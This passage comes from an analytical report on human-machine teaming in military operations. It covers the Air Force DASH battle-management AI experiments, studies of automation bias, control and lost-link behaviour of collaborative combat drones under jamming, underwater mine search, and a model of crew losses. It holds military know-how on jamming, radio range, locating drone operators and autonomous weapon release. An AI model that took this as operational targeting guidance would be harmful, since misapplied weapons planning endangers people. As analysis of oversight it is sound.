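*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first experiment, in which American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools and a similar one with the new software. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* covers the second, which compared human teams with and without software. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the main results of the third, which compared AI tools with people from the American, Canadian and British forces. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds important caveats from the director, Col. John Ohlund.

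| Experiment | Task | Speed | Options | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Judge which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | Decision time fell sevenfold | Three times as many valid ones with software | Similar for software and people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Software: under 10 seconds | Officially 30 times as many with software | Officially, similar accuracy for software and people |
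| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draw up plans for a battle | Software: under a minute; people: about 19 minutes | More from at least one tool | Workable plans: 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |

The gain in speed is too large to dismiss, but the other results are harder to interpret. In DASH 1, battle managers used the software in their second scenario, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

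Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran DASH 2, gave more modest figures than the official account. He told The War Zone that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's options would not have worked. One kind of mistake was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. According to the U.S. Department of War, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review the solutions to a single problem. Extra options are useful only if something narrows them down, and if software does that too, it further limits what the person chooses from.

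DASH 3 produced the most striking comparison but also the least fair. The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for people's performance in general. That tool's company had converted all the briefing documents and spreadsheets into a form its software could use. The people had about 20 pages to read, problems outside their normal training and stand-ins for the classified data they usually work with. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing a course of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out. Weather, which had caused problems for software in DASH 2, entered the simulation only when staff added airfield closures and delays by hand.

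The comparison also leaves out how well people choose among the software's plans, which a tightly coupled system depends on. The nearest evidence comes from one participant, First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That suggests battle managers were correcting the plans and not just approving them, at least while the tools were new to them.

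A successor in May 2026, called MASH, linked three tools from different teams. One identified objects, the next matched weapons and other resources to them, and the last drew up plans. A captain who had needed up to an hour for one task said his team could now do five or six in that time, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Ohlund said early trends showed faster decisions, but the analysis was unfinished and he gave no error rates. Errors matter more when tools are chained. If each were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. A person who sees only the finished plan may struggle to tell if the first tool misidentified the target. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley said another DASH experiment in 2026 freed some of the operators' mental capacity,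 but gave no figures for speed or errors.

In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund places the person "on the loop" when the computer sorts and ranks everything and the person "will then just make some final decisions". By the more usual definition, that person is still in the loop, because nothing happens without their approval. But their role does change, because someone who no longer helps work out the options knows less about why those options were chosen.

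### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. It causes errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. It is one suspected cause of accidents such as those of 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject sound advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

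Horowitz and Kahn tested these tendencies on about 9,000 adults in nine countries (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; journal version 2024). Each person judged whether the aircraft in ten pictures were friendly or hostile, with a limit of 10 seconds in the easier rounds and 7 in the harder ones. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

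People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20% of the time after receiving advice from AI. The figure peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more and dropped to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge helps them judge when to rely on it. This evidence is indirect, because changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, and these figures include both right and wrong advice. People who were more skilled at the task also changed their answers less often. Those who got every practice picture right did so 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

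In 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Their statistical model predicts that, in the easier rounds, cadets would follow wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. The model adjusts for scores in the practice rounds, which matters because the cadets got 77% of those right and the comparison group 52%, barely better than chance.

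This is encouraging, but as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The cadets took part three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar, and they all came from one selective American academy. They were also students looking at pictures, and nothing happened to them if they were wrong.

The study gives less reliable evidence on algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that, in the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets rejected correct advice 44% of the time and the public 45%. But the advice was correct in only about half of those rounds, so for the 44% figure to be right, cadets must have rejected nearly nine in ten correct answers. More likely, the count includes many participants who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

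Neither experiment tested errors of omission, which may be the larger problem. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of drone control, unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting. Checking every target that Maven marks won't reveal a missile launcher that it missed.

### Approval when time is short

A person's approval is a real check only if that person has time to think, evidence that doesn't come from the recommendation, and a practical way to say no. Short deadlines limit the first two. Couch and Miller state that, for a single decision, a person cannot be in the loop while AI also makes the decision faster. A person who works through the same evidence uses up most of the time saved, and approval without that review adds little.

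In Claude's figures for DASH 2, people took 16 minutes to produce three options, or more than five minutes for each. A commander who receives ten options after eight seconds and has a minute to choose can spend six seconds on each. That may be enough time to notice an absurd choice of weapon, but not to recheck the fuel, weather and enemy defences for every plan.

Better software can weaken the person's check further. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. DASH 3's best tool produced workable plans 97% of the time, so a battle manager using it would see about 32 workable plans for each unworkable one and would find it hard to stay alert for the exception. Using the software might still lead to fewer mistakes overall than people working alone,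 but it would be wrong to count the person's approval as a second, independent safeguard.

There is little direct evidence on how much a shorter deadline matters. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds had a shorter time limit and completely hid one of the aircraft's features, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

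The time available for human approval is also not always the main issue. Early reports on Israel's Lavender system, which suggested targets in Gaza, said that operators had only seconds to review each one. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect and attribute how Israeli forces used the system to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If so, a policy set well before any particular strike affected the risk of error more than the final approval did.

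Training has the most experimental support of any remedy, though most of it comes from the West Point result. Two other remedies, displaying uncertainty and forcing people to review the advice, have less support.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when told that it was still being tested. Comparable members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. Information about reliability may therefore help people who know how to use it. But the participants were given one sentence about the adviser's history, while a display like Couch and Miller's would give new figures for each target, and Couch and Miller report no trial of it with pilots. Kahn and colleagues also warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or take too much effort to follow.

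In both picture experiments, everyone had to answer before seeing the advice, which is a form of forced review, so the cadets' 8.3% comes from favourable conditions. A battle manager who starts with a ranked list of plans has no earlier judgement to compare it with. Requiring that judgement every time would add back the 16 minutes the software saves, so forced review makes most sense for a few important decisions. Couch and Miller suggest something similar, with people in the loop for higher-level decisions and on the loop for lower-level ones.

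### The risks that tight coupling suits

Tight coupling works best where the main danger is a wrong judgement and someone has time to correct it. Examples are planning tomorrow's airstrike and deciding whether a vehicle near a hospital is a missile launcher. In both cases the software can find things a tired person would miss, and the person can add knowledge the software lacks. Tight coupling is much less suitable when the threat will arrive before anyone can weigh the software's advice, which is why the F-16's collision-avoidance system takes control without waiting for the pilot's approval.

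Good advice can also make dangerous work safer. A pilot whose display shows a missile battery in time can fly around it. But a system that needs the pilot's judgement in the cockpit keeps the pilot within range of other batteries, including any the sensors missed. Remote pilots are safe because they are far away, not because of the software on their screens. Nguyen, the DASH 3 participant, belongs to a squadron that works aboard radar aircraft, and its crews will still be aboard even if software drafts their plans in under a minute.

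Software could reduce exposure indirectly by letting fewer people do the same job. If a targeting staff of twenty replaces one of two thousand, a commander can keep most of the people no longer needed out of range of enemy missiles. Faster targeting could also increase exposure when crewed aircraft carry out the strikes, because more targets can mean more flights over defended territory.

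## Loose coupling: machines sent ahead into defended airspace

Uncrewed aircraft could make some of those flights in place of crewed ones. But defended airspace is a bad place to control a drone closely, because each instruction from a distant operator has to arrive by radio, so a drone is less useful there the more often it needs help.

### Why control loosens

Jamming is the most direct obstacle. A jammer transmits noise on a link's frequencies. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the nearer transmitter has a large advantage. Suppose a drone is 200 miles from its operator and 20 miles from a jammer, and both transmit with equal power. The noise reaches the drone (200/20)² = 100 times as strong as the operator's signal.

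Narrow beams, rapid changes of frequency and sending less data can make up much of this difference. An order to patrol an area is a short message that the operator can repeat until it gets through, while steering by hand requires continuous video. Loose control can therefore work under jamming that makes tight control impossible.

The horizon is another limit. Radios that carry video mostly use frequencies that travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth eventually blocks them. For antennas at heights h₁ and h₂ in feet, a standard estimate of the longest possible range in miles is:

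range = √(2h₁) + √(2h₂)

An antenna on the ground can reach a drone flying at 40,000 feet from about 280 miles away. If the drone drops to 500 feet to avoid enemy radar, the range falls to about 30 miles. A fighter at 40,000 feet could still reach the low drone from about 310 miles away, if no hills were in between. The specification for the first CCAs calls for a combat radius of 805 miles, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Air Force Goes Split Buy*. At that distance, a CCA would be far beyond the reach of a ground antenna at its base.

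Satellites can relay signals beyond the horizon, but they add delay. A geostationary satellite is about 22,000 miles up, so an order and its reply travel nearly 90,000 miles, which takes about half a second. Processing can stretch the delay to more than a second, and a drone flying at 600 miles an hour covers 880 feet each second. The delay hardly matters on a surveillance flight, but it is why the Air Force long had crews near the runway land its Reapers over a direct link. Controlling a drone in a dogfight by satellite would be much harder.

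Finally, an enemy can locate a radio transmitter by measuring its signal's direction from two receivers some distance apart and finding where the two lines cross. This can expose both a drone sending reports and a pilot sending orders. Narrow beams and short bursts make signals harder to detect, and sending fewer signals also helps. A pilot who corrects a drone every minute transmits 60 times an hour, while one who sets a goal and leaves the drone alone may transmit once. Looser control can therefore protect a pilot who is flying nearby, as well as letting people stay farther away.

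Before take-off, planners can calculate the horizon and the delay, and a commander can decide when to keep radio silence. Jamming may begin at any moment, so the drone needs instructions for it in advance.

### A mission from order to report

Suppose two F-22 pilots have to pass a missile battery and know only roughly where it is. They send a CCA 100 miles ahead to find the battery's radar. Before take-off, planners loaded the aircraft with maps, known threats and instructions for what to do if it loses its link. In flight, one pilot sends it the goal, a search area, a deadline and limits, such as a boundary it must not cross and a ban on firing.

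The order can be more or less detailed. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes a flight in which an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20, an older drone standing in for a CCA. The pilot had it perform tactical manoeuvres, change waypoints, fly combat air patrols and carry out simulated engagements. A new waypoint leaves the software little to decide. On a patrol it has to work out the turns and timing, and an engagement probably leaves it the most to decide.

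Next, the onboard software turns the order into a plan. It finds a route that fits the fuel, the time and the boundary, and changes the route if another radar appears. This mission software is separate from the software that keeps the jet stable. The Air Force also buys it separately from the aircraft, an approach the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls "software sold separately". Six companies are competing to supply it. Two identical jets running different software could therefore differ in neglect tolerance, the time a pilot can safely leave one alone, and a software update could change it.

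The goal and the limits may conflict. If the radar appears to have moved ten miles beyond the boundary, the software can request permission to follow it. If nobody can answer, a well-designed system gives up the goal rather than break a limit. Tight limits make the drone more predictable, but also more likely to return without achieving its goal.

When the CCA finds the radar, a short message with the type of radar, its position, the time and a confidence figure may be enough, without video. If jamming blocks the message, the aircraft can store it and send it later, but the information gets old. A mobile launcher driving at 30 miles an hour could be ten miles away after 20 minutes. The pilots then have to decide whether to trust the report, send the CCA back for another look or change their own route.

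### When the link fails

An uncrewed aircraft's software usually starts the lost-link behaviour when the regular signals from the operator have stopped for a set time. If that time is too short, the aircraft abandons its task whenever a wing blocks the antenna in a turn, but if it is too long, the aircraft keeps following an order that the operator may be trying to cancel.

| Option | What the aircraft does | Main advantage | Main risk |
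|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies a planned route home | Usually saves the aircraft | The enemy can end the mission just by jamming |
| Hold | Circles in a set area and tries to reconnect | Keeps the mission available | It uses up fuel in a place the enemy may be able to reach |
| Continue | Pursues its last goal within its limits | Denies the enemy an easy success | The order may be out of date |
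| Abort | Stops the task and lands at the nearest suitable place or crashes in a chosen area | Prevents an aimless flight | The aircraft is lost or the enemy recovers it |

Returning to base is the natural choice in peacetime, but it works only if the aircraft can determine its position. In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone almost intact. An Iranian engineer claimed that his colleagues had cut its link and then used false satellite-navigation signals to make it land in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction. Whichever account is right, an enemy can plan around a predictable response to jamming. A returning drone may also be unable to identify itself to friendly air defences as it approaches.

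The return behaviour may also fail to start. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test in Maryland and flew into restricted airspace near Washington because a software fault kept it from turning back. In September 2009 a Reaper over Afghanistan stopped responding and headed for the border, and the Air Force sent a crewed F-15E to shoot it down. This worked because the airspace was uncontested. Sending a crew to chase a stray drone past working missile batteries would expose them to the danger the drone was meant to spare them.

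Holding suits short interruptions. But at 500 miles an hour, every ten minutes of circling uses enough fuel to fly about 80 miles, and a circling aircraft is fairly easy to shoot down. The best place for an aircraft to hold is outside the range of enemy missiles, where it may also be out of the jammer's range, but it then has to fly back into missile range.

The choice between continuing and returning matters most when people are relying on the drone. A CCA might be assigned to jam a missile battery's radar while a crewed fighter passes. Turning for home when it loses contact would be safest for the CCA, but the fighter would arrive unprotected, and its pilot might not know because the link that would have carried the warning has failed. But if the pilot has called off the attack in the meantime, a CCA that continues alone could interfere with the new plan or alert the enemy to it.

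Aborting is the last resort when fuel is low or the aircraft can't determine its position. It can keep a faulty aircraft away from people on the ground if planners have chosen an empty area and the aircraft can find it. Aborting over enemy territory also risks giving the enemy the aircraft's sensors, software and perhaps an unfired missile.

Planners can combine the options. An unarmed scout might hold for two minutes, continue its search for ten and then return. An armed aircraft might keep searching and jamming but not fire, which would also make it easier to comply with legal limits on attacks after a lost link. Making sure nearby crews know the plan matters as much as choosing it. A pilot who knows that a CCA that has lost its link will climb to 35,000 feet and turn south can stay out of its way without any contact.

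### The CCA programme in December 2026

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is the largest current attempt to build such aircraft. Its forerunners include a 2017 experiment that tested autonomous flight in an F-16 during simulated strikes and a 2023 project to put autonomy software into six more F-16s. By April 2024 the Air Force had narrowed the competition for a purpose-built aircraft to General Atomics and Anduril. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, as Janes reported. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026).

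On 17 June 2026 the Air Force ordered both designs into production as the FQ-42 and the FQ-44, dropping the "Y" that marks a prototype. Their official names have been Vengeance and Fury since September. The planned numbers have risen quickly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’* gives the original plan as 100 aircraft by 2029. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) gives the current plan as 500 by 2032 and 1,000 overall. Trevithick expects the first to enter service around the end of the decade.

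The aircraft are supposed to be attritable, meaning cheap enough that commanders accept losing some in combat. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, the exact price is classified, but the Air Force says it is meeting its goal of a third of the price of an F-35, or less than about $30 million. At that price, losing three CCAs would cost roughly as much as losing one F-35, but no pilot would be killed or captured. That may be a good exchange in a major war, but $30 million is still a lot to lose because of a badly chosen lost-link rule.

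Tests in 2026 moved from detailed commands towards broader ones, while the decision to fire stayed with people.

| Test | What people decided | What the aircraft did |
|---|---|---|
| YFQ-42A flight with new autonomy software, reported in February | An operator on the ground gave the commands | Carried them out for more than four hours |
| YFQ-44A missile firing, July | An operator decided to release the weapon, within limits set by a pilot | Carried out the firing sequence |
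| F-22 and YFQ-44A flight, October | The pilot gave high-level tactical orders | Interpreted them, manoeuvred and performed simulated combat tasks |
| YFQ-42A missile firing, November | An operator decided to release the weapon, under the programme's general rule | Fired from its internal weapons bay |

Before the July test, the aircraft flew with dummy weapons and was then tested in simulation to check that it carried out an operator's commands correctly. D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*, notes that the missile's markings suggest it had a live warhead. The target was digital, so the test provides much more evidence about launching a missile than about finding and identifying an enemy aircraft. Anduril called it an "end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike", which could mean that only the target was over the horizon or that the operator was. If the operator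 was, the test is more relevant to distant operations.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCAs will not use weapons autonomously, and that a human operator keeps command and control "at all times". It also quotes Gen. Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying the tests support the aircraft's ability to carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both can be true if a person approves a particular shot and the software then handles the launch. But the Air Force doesn't say how long an approval lasts. Control over the shot is tight if the approval expires after five seconds, but if it lasts ten minutes, the aircraft could fire after the situation has changed and the person has lost the chance to object.

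Jamming also makes the promise of control at all times hard to keep, because an operator can't command an aircraft that receives nothing. The promise could hold if CCAs went only where their links worked, but that would keep them out of much of the airspace they are meant for. It could also hold if the Air Force's definition of control included limits set before the link failed, but that would be ordinary loose coupling.

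The October flight came closest to the relationship that planners want. Fighters had already flown beside both CCA designs in the summer, but D'Urso (2026) points out in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that their pilots had not controlled the drones. In October, an F-22 pilot acted as what the Air Force called an airborne "quarterback" for a single YFQ-44A, and the software determined how to carry out the orders. This was goal-based control, but it relied on a working link. Because the flight involved only one drone, it doesn't show how many a pilot can manage.

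Other tests have begun to involve several drones. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November, Shield AI's Hivemind software let CCAs fly in formation and carry out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Drones that keep their own formation need fewer orders from a pilot, though they depend more on one another. The links between them are usually shorter than the link to a person, and so harder to jam.

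In early December, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first exercise with a large force. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that the exercise usually focuses on networks and command links. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, of the unit preparing CCAs for service, had said in September that the drones would join older and newer crewed fighters in a practice attack on enemy air power. He wanted to learn, among other things, whether "the button I push to say 'target'" would work properly. His remark suggests that a person will still pick the target, with a single action, and leave much of the rest to the aircraft.

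### Pilot or command centre?

Bartlett's button could be in a cockpit or at a desk. *Cockpit or Command Center*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, favours control by the mission leader when events change quickly and by a command centre when many aircraft must concentrate on one objective. A pilot sees the local fight first, but a command centre has a wider view of the war and already matches aircraft to targets in the daily plan called the air tasking order.

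CSIS gives the example of F-35s hunting enemy fighters with CCAs. A command post learns that an enemy squadron is about to attack a valuable support aircraft, such as a tanker or radar aircraft, hundreds of miles away. It sends the CCAs to defend that aircraft, and the F-35s continue "at greater risk than originally planned". The decision may well save lives overall, since a radar aircraft can have a crew of about twenty. But it removes protection the F-35 pilots had planned on, and they may learn of the change late if they are keeping radio silence or the enemy is jamming them.

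The controller's location also affects how tight the coupling can be. A pilot 50 miles from a drone has a direct link with almost no delay, which would allow close control, but also has an aircraft to fly and so has little attention to spare. A command centre can give each drone a full-time operator, but its link has to pass through satellites or relays that an enemy can attack. Both arrangements may therefore end up loose over defended territory. They differ more in good conditions, such as a quiet patrol with a working satellite link, when a command centre could supervise a drone more closely than a busy fighter pilot could.

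The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want to be able to pass control of drones back and forth between their operators, Trevithick reports. A drone that has orders from both a pilot and a command centre needs a rule about whose order counts, and its lost-link behaviour must follow the same rule. Suppose the command centre redirects a CCA and then the pilot's link to it fails. If "continue" means following the pilot's last order, the CCA goes back to the F-35s, but if it means following the latest order from anyone, the CCA goes where the command centre sent it.

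Australia has tested an arrangement between these two with the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed for the Royal Australian Air Force. In December 2025 a Ghost Bat shot down a target drone with an AIM-120 missile. According to Boeing, a crewed Super Hornet fighter tracked the target and shared its position, the Ghost Bat moved into place, and an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft authorised the shot. A person also made the decision to fire in the American test seven months later, but the target in that test was digital.

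A radar aircraft combines some advantages of the cockpit and the command centre. From high altitude it can reach drones hundreds of miles away without a satellite, and its crew includes specialists who don't have to fly. But it is large, transmits powerful radar signals and carries about a dozen people, which makes it an attractive target. As long-range missiles force it farther back, its links weaken and control over the drones has to loosen. The Ghost Bat has since flown in Valiant Shield, a large exercise in the Pacific, and in July 2026 the U.S. Air Force sent F-15EX fighters to Japan to test teaming with it.

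### Under the sea

An aircraft that loses its link to the operator may regain it, but an underwater vehicle rarely has a good link at all. Seawater conducts electricity and absorbs radio waves, so most radio signals fade within a few feet of the surface. Very low frequencies reach some tens of feet down, but they carry little data and require enormous transmitters. Satellite navigation doesn't work under water either.

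Sound travels much farther, but at only about 1,500 metres a second. A question to a vehicle 15 kilometres away takes ten seconds to arrive, and the answer takes another ten. Underwater sound links also carry too little data for live video at such distances, and an enemy can hear them. A vehicle can surface to use its radio, but this interrupts its work and may reveal its position. Loose coupling is therefore normal for an underwater vehicle without a cable, even when no enemy is interfering.

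The US Navy's use of REMUS vehicles in Iraq in 2003 shows how people work with such a machine. Coalition forces needed to clear the port of Umm Qasr of mines before ships could bring in humanitarian aid. Operators programmed a search area into the REMUS, a small torpedo-shaped vehicle that two people can carry, and put it in the water. It travelled back and forth along parallel lines, recording the seabed with sonar. When it returned, the operators copied the recordings to a computer and looked for shapes that might be mines.

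During the search, the operators had almost no control. Afterwards, a person had to examine the image before anyone treated a shape as a mine, so the coupling was tight for the decision that mattered most. Waiting to review the images works because a mine on the seabed will usually still be there hours later. It would not work for a CCA looking for a mobile missile launcher, because the launcher may have left before the aircraft gets home.

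Failure is also easier to handle at REMUS's walking pace than in a jet, which can't stop to wait for instructions. REMUS is slightly buoyant, so if it stops it floats to the surface, where its operators may be able to find it. It saved divers from searching the murky harbour by hand, but they still faced danger when they went down to inspect the suspicious objects it found.

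## What counts as risk to operators

REMUS made the search at Umm Qasr safer for the divers, but a mine it missed could have killed the crew of an aid ship. A claim that a machine lowers the risk of an operation means little unless it's clear whose risk falls.

### Whose risk?

Risk to operators is the chance that the people who fly with, direct or supervise a system are killed, wounded or captured. Risk to mission is the chance that the military task fails, whatever happens to the operators. Civilians and other friendly forces, such as mechanics at an airbase or troops waiting for air support, face separate risks.

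One decision can raise some of these risks and lower others. If two F-22 pilots send a CCA to look for a missile battery instead of searching themselves, their own risk falls. But the risk to mission rises if a decoy fools the CCA more easily than it would fool a pilot. Crews who later fly past, relying on the CCA's report, are in more danger if the report is wrong. If the CCA is armed and mistakes a civilian radar for a military one, it could kill the people who work there.

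The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on risk uses two broader terms. "Risk to mission" concerns the probability and consequences of failing to achieve military objectives. "Risk to force" concerns the ability to provide and sustain enough military resources, both people and equipment. Commanders often use "risk to force" more narrowly to mean the danger to their troops.

The manual's definition is too broad for judging autonomous aircraft. If an enemy shoots down three uncrewed jets instead of three crewed ones, the force still loses three aircraft, but no pilots die. The Strategy Bridge's *Risk Hindered Decision Making* dismisses both terms as "legacy terms or fallacies". That critique is about strategic competition between states, and it may be right in that context. For a single mission, the two terms are still useful as long as planners count people separately from machines.

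### Why losing a machine is different

Commanders plan to recover and reuse attritable aircraft such as CCAs, unlike expendable weapons such as cruise missiles, which fly only once. But they will send attritable aircraft where they expect to lose some.

The main reason for the different treatment is that nobody dies when a robot is lost. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *TEAMING*, Maj. Cory Wallace, who led the US Army's work on requirements for robotic combat vehicles, said that no one would cry if a robot didn't make it home. He wanted to "offload tactical risk onto a robot" because he expected future battlefields to be more lethal.

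A lost crew is also hard to replace. Training a new F-35 pilot costs about $10 million and takes years, and developing an experienced flight leader takes much longer. An enemy can interrogate a captured pilot or use the pilot as a bargaining chip. A downed pilot also puts rescuers at risk. In 1972, eleven other Americans died in the effort to rescue one American navigator in Vietnam.

The absence of a crew can matter politically even when the machine is expensive. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because the expected 150 deaths would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He also said that a person aboard would have made a big difference.

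Whether an aircraft is attritable also depends on how fast industry can replace it. If every aircraft in a fleet flew once a day and 3.5% of flights ended in a loss, half the fleet would be gone in about 20 days without replacements. An air force that had bought 500 CCAs might accept the first few losses easily and then begin to protect the rest, much as it would crewed fighters.

### A simple model of crew losses

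The benefit to crews can be estimated with four numbers:

expected crew losses = sorties × loss rate × crew per aircraft × chance of not being recovered

A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, and the loss rate is the share of sorties from which the aircraft doesn't return. The last term is the chance that someone aboard a lost aircraft dies, goes missing or is captured before rescuers arrive.

Suppose a force flies 100 sorties forward, close to enemy missiles, with a loss rate of 3.5%, and another 100 farther back, with a loss rate of 0.5%. Each aircraft has one pilot, and a pilot whose aircraft is lost has a 0.6 chance of not being recovered. These figures are illustrative. The table compares this force with two others in which drones fly the forward sorties. The remaining pilots stay back in one of these forces and fly closer to control the drones in the other, which raises their loss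 rate to 1.5%.

| Arrangement | Pilots lost forward | Pilots lost in the rear | Total | Chance of losing no pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots in all aircraft | 100 × 0.035 × 1 × 0.6 = 2.1 | 100 × 0.005 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 2.4 | 9% |
| Uncrewed forward, pilots stay back | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 74% |
| Uncrewed forward, pilots fly closer | 0 | 100 × 0.015 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 40% |

(The last column assumes that the outcome of each flight is independent of the others. In practice a single ambush could bring down several aircraft.)

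Most of the saving comes from taking pilots out of the forward aircraft, which prevents 2.1 expected losses however tight the control is. But if the drones need such close control that pilots have to follow them forward, 0.6 of the saving disappears. Looser control would let those pilots stay back, and so would a link that worked at longer range.

American B-52 crews flew 729 sorties over North Vietnam in December 1972 and lost 15 aircraft, or about 2%. Of the 92 people aboard the lost aircraft, 33 died or went missing, 33 became prisoners and rescuers recovered 26. The chance of not being recovered was 0.72, somewhat worse than in the example. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition lost fewer than one aircraft in a thousand sorties. At that rate, 100 forward sorties would lead to the loss of at most 0.06 pilots on average, so replacing crews with drones would save very few lives.

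Commanders could also cancel the benefit by changing how they use the aircraft. With pilots flying closer, at a loss rate of 1.5%, it would take about 267 rear sorties to lose as many pilots as the fully crewed force. Commanders might order that many because each one seemed safer.

The expected loss also depends on how many people are aboard the controlling aircraft. Suppose a radar aircraft with a crew of 12 controls the drones and flies 100 sorties at the lower loss rate of 0.5%. With the same chance of recovery, the expected loss is 3.6 people, more than if fighter pilots had flown all the missions. A radar aircraft would probably need fewer sorties, since it can stay up for many hours and control several groups of drones. But a radar aircraft such as the E-7 has no ejection seats, so its crew would be less likely to survive being hit.

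The model leaves out wounded pilots who make it home, people on the ground, and rescuers who die looking for a crew. It also includes no added danger from the drones themselves. Steven Fendley, whose company Kratos makes uncrewed aircraft, told Inside Unmanned Systems that a mission with four crewed aircraft might have 20 uncrewed ones added. He called keeping the four crews safe throughout "incredibly challenging".

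The omission of people on the ground could be serious in the Pacific. A CCA has a combat radius of 805 miles, so unless it refuels in the air, it has to take off within that distance of its target area. China has ballistic missiles with ranges of more than 2,000 miles. The mechanics who arm and refuel the aircraft may therefore be in more danger than the pilots who control it.

### Drone crews under attack in Ukraine

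People who control drones from the ground can also be within the enemy's reach. Many drone crews in Ukraine work a few miles from enemy troops, whereas American Reaper crews in Nevada were thousands of miles from the people they were fighting in Afghanistan.

The most common attack drones there are small first-person-view (FPV) drones that carry explosives and that a pilot steers by live video. The crews stay close partly because the radio links have limited range. By the horizon estimate used earlier for CCAs, an antenna on a 20-foot mast can reach a drone flying at 300 feet from about 31 miles away. When the drone drops to five feet to hit a vehicle, the range falls to under 10 miles, and trees and buildings shorten it further.

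That puts the crew well inside the area where enemy drones hunt. Dowling's *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization* describes a "kill zone" that has expanded to as much as 15.5 miles from the line of contact. A second drone relaying the signal from higher up lets the crew move back, though not necessarily out of this zone.

An enemy can find a crew by taking bearings on its radio signals, by intercepting drone video that shows the launch site, or by following a returning drone. Aerial cameras may also spot antennas, parked vehicles or the people who bring batteries and explosives. Crews often put the antenna some distance from their shelter and connect the two by cable, so that an attack on the signal's source misses the people.

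Russia's Rubicon formation does this hunting systematically. The defence ministry set it up in August 2024, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) counts its creation among the Russian military's most important developments of 2024–2025. According to the analyst Rob Lee, cited in Kulish's *What's it like to fight against Rubicon, elite Russian drone unit* (2026), its units specialise, with some using FPV drones near the front, some flying reconnaissance, and others striking deep behind Ukrainian lines.

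Ukrainian forces hunt Rubicon's crews in turn. After an operation called Vivaldi, the Ukrainian general Andrii Biletskyi said his corps had used drones without limit against every Rubicon position it found. He also said Rubicon's morale had fallen sharply (Zoria, 2026, *Russia's Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots*).

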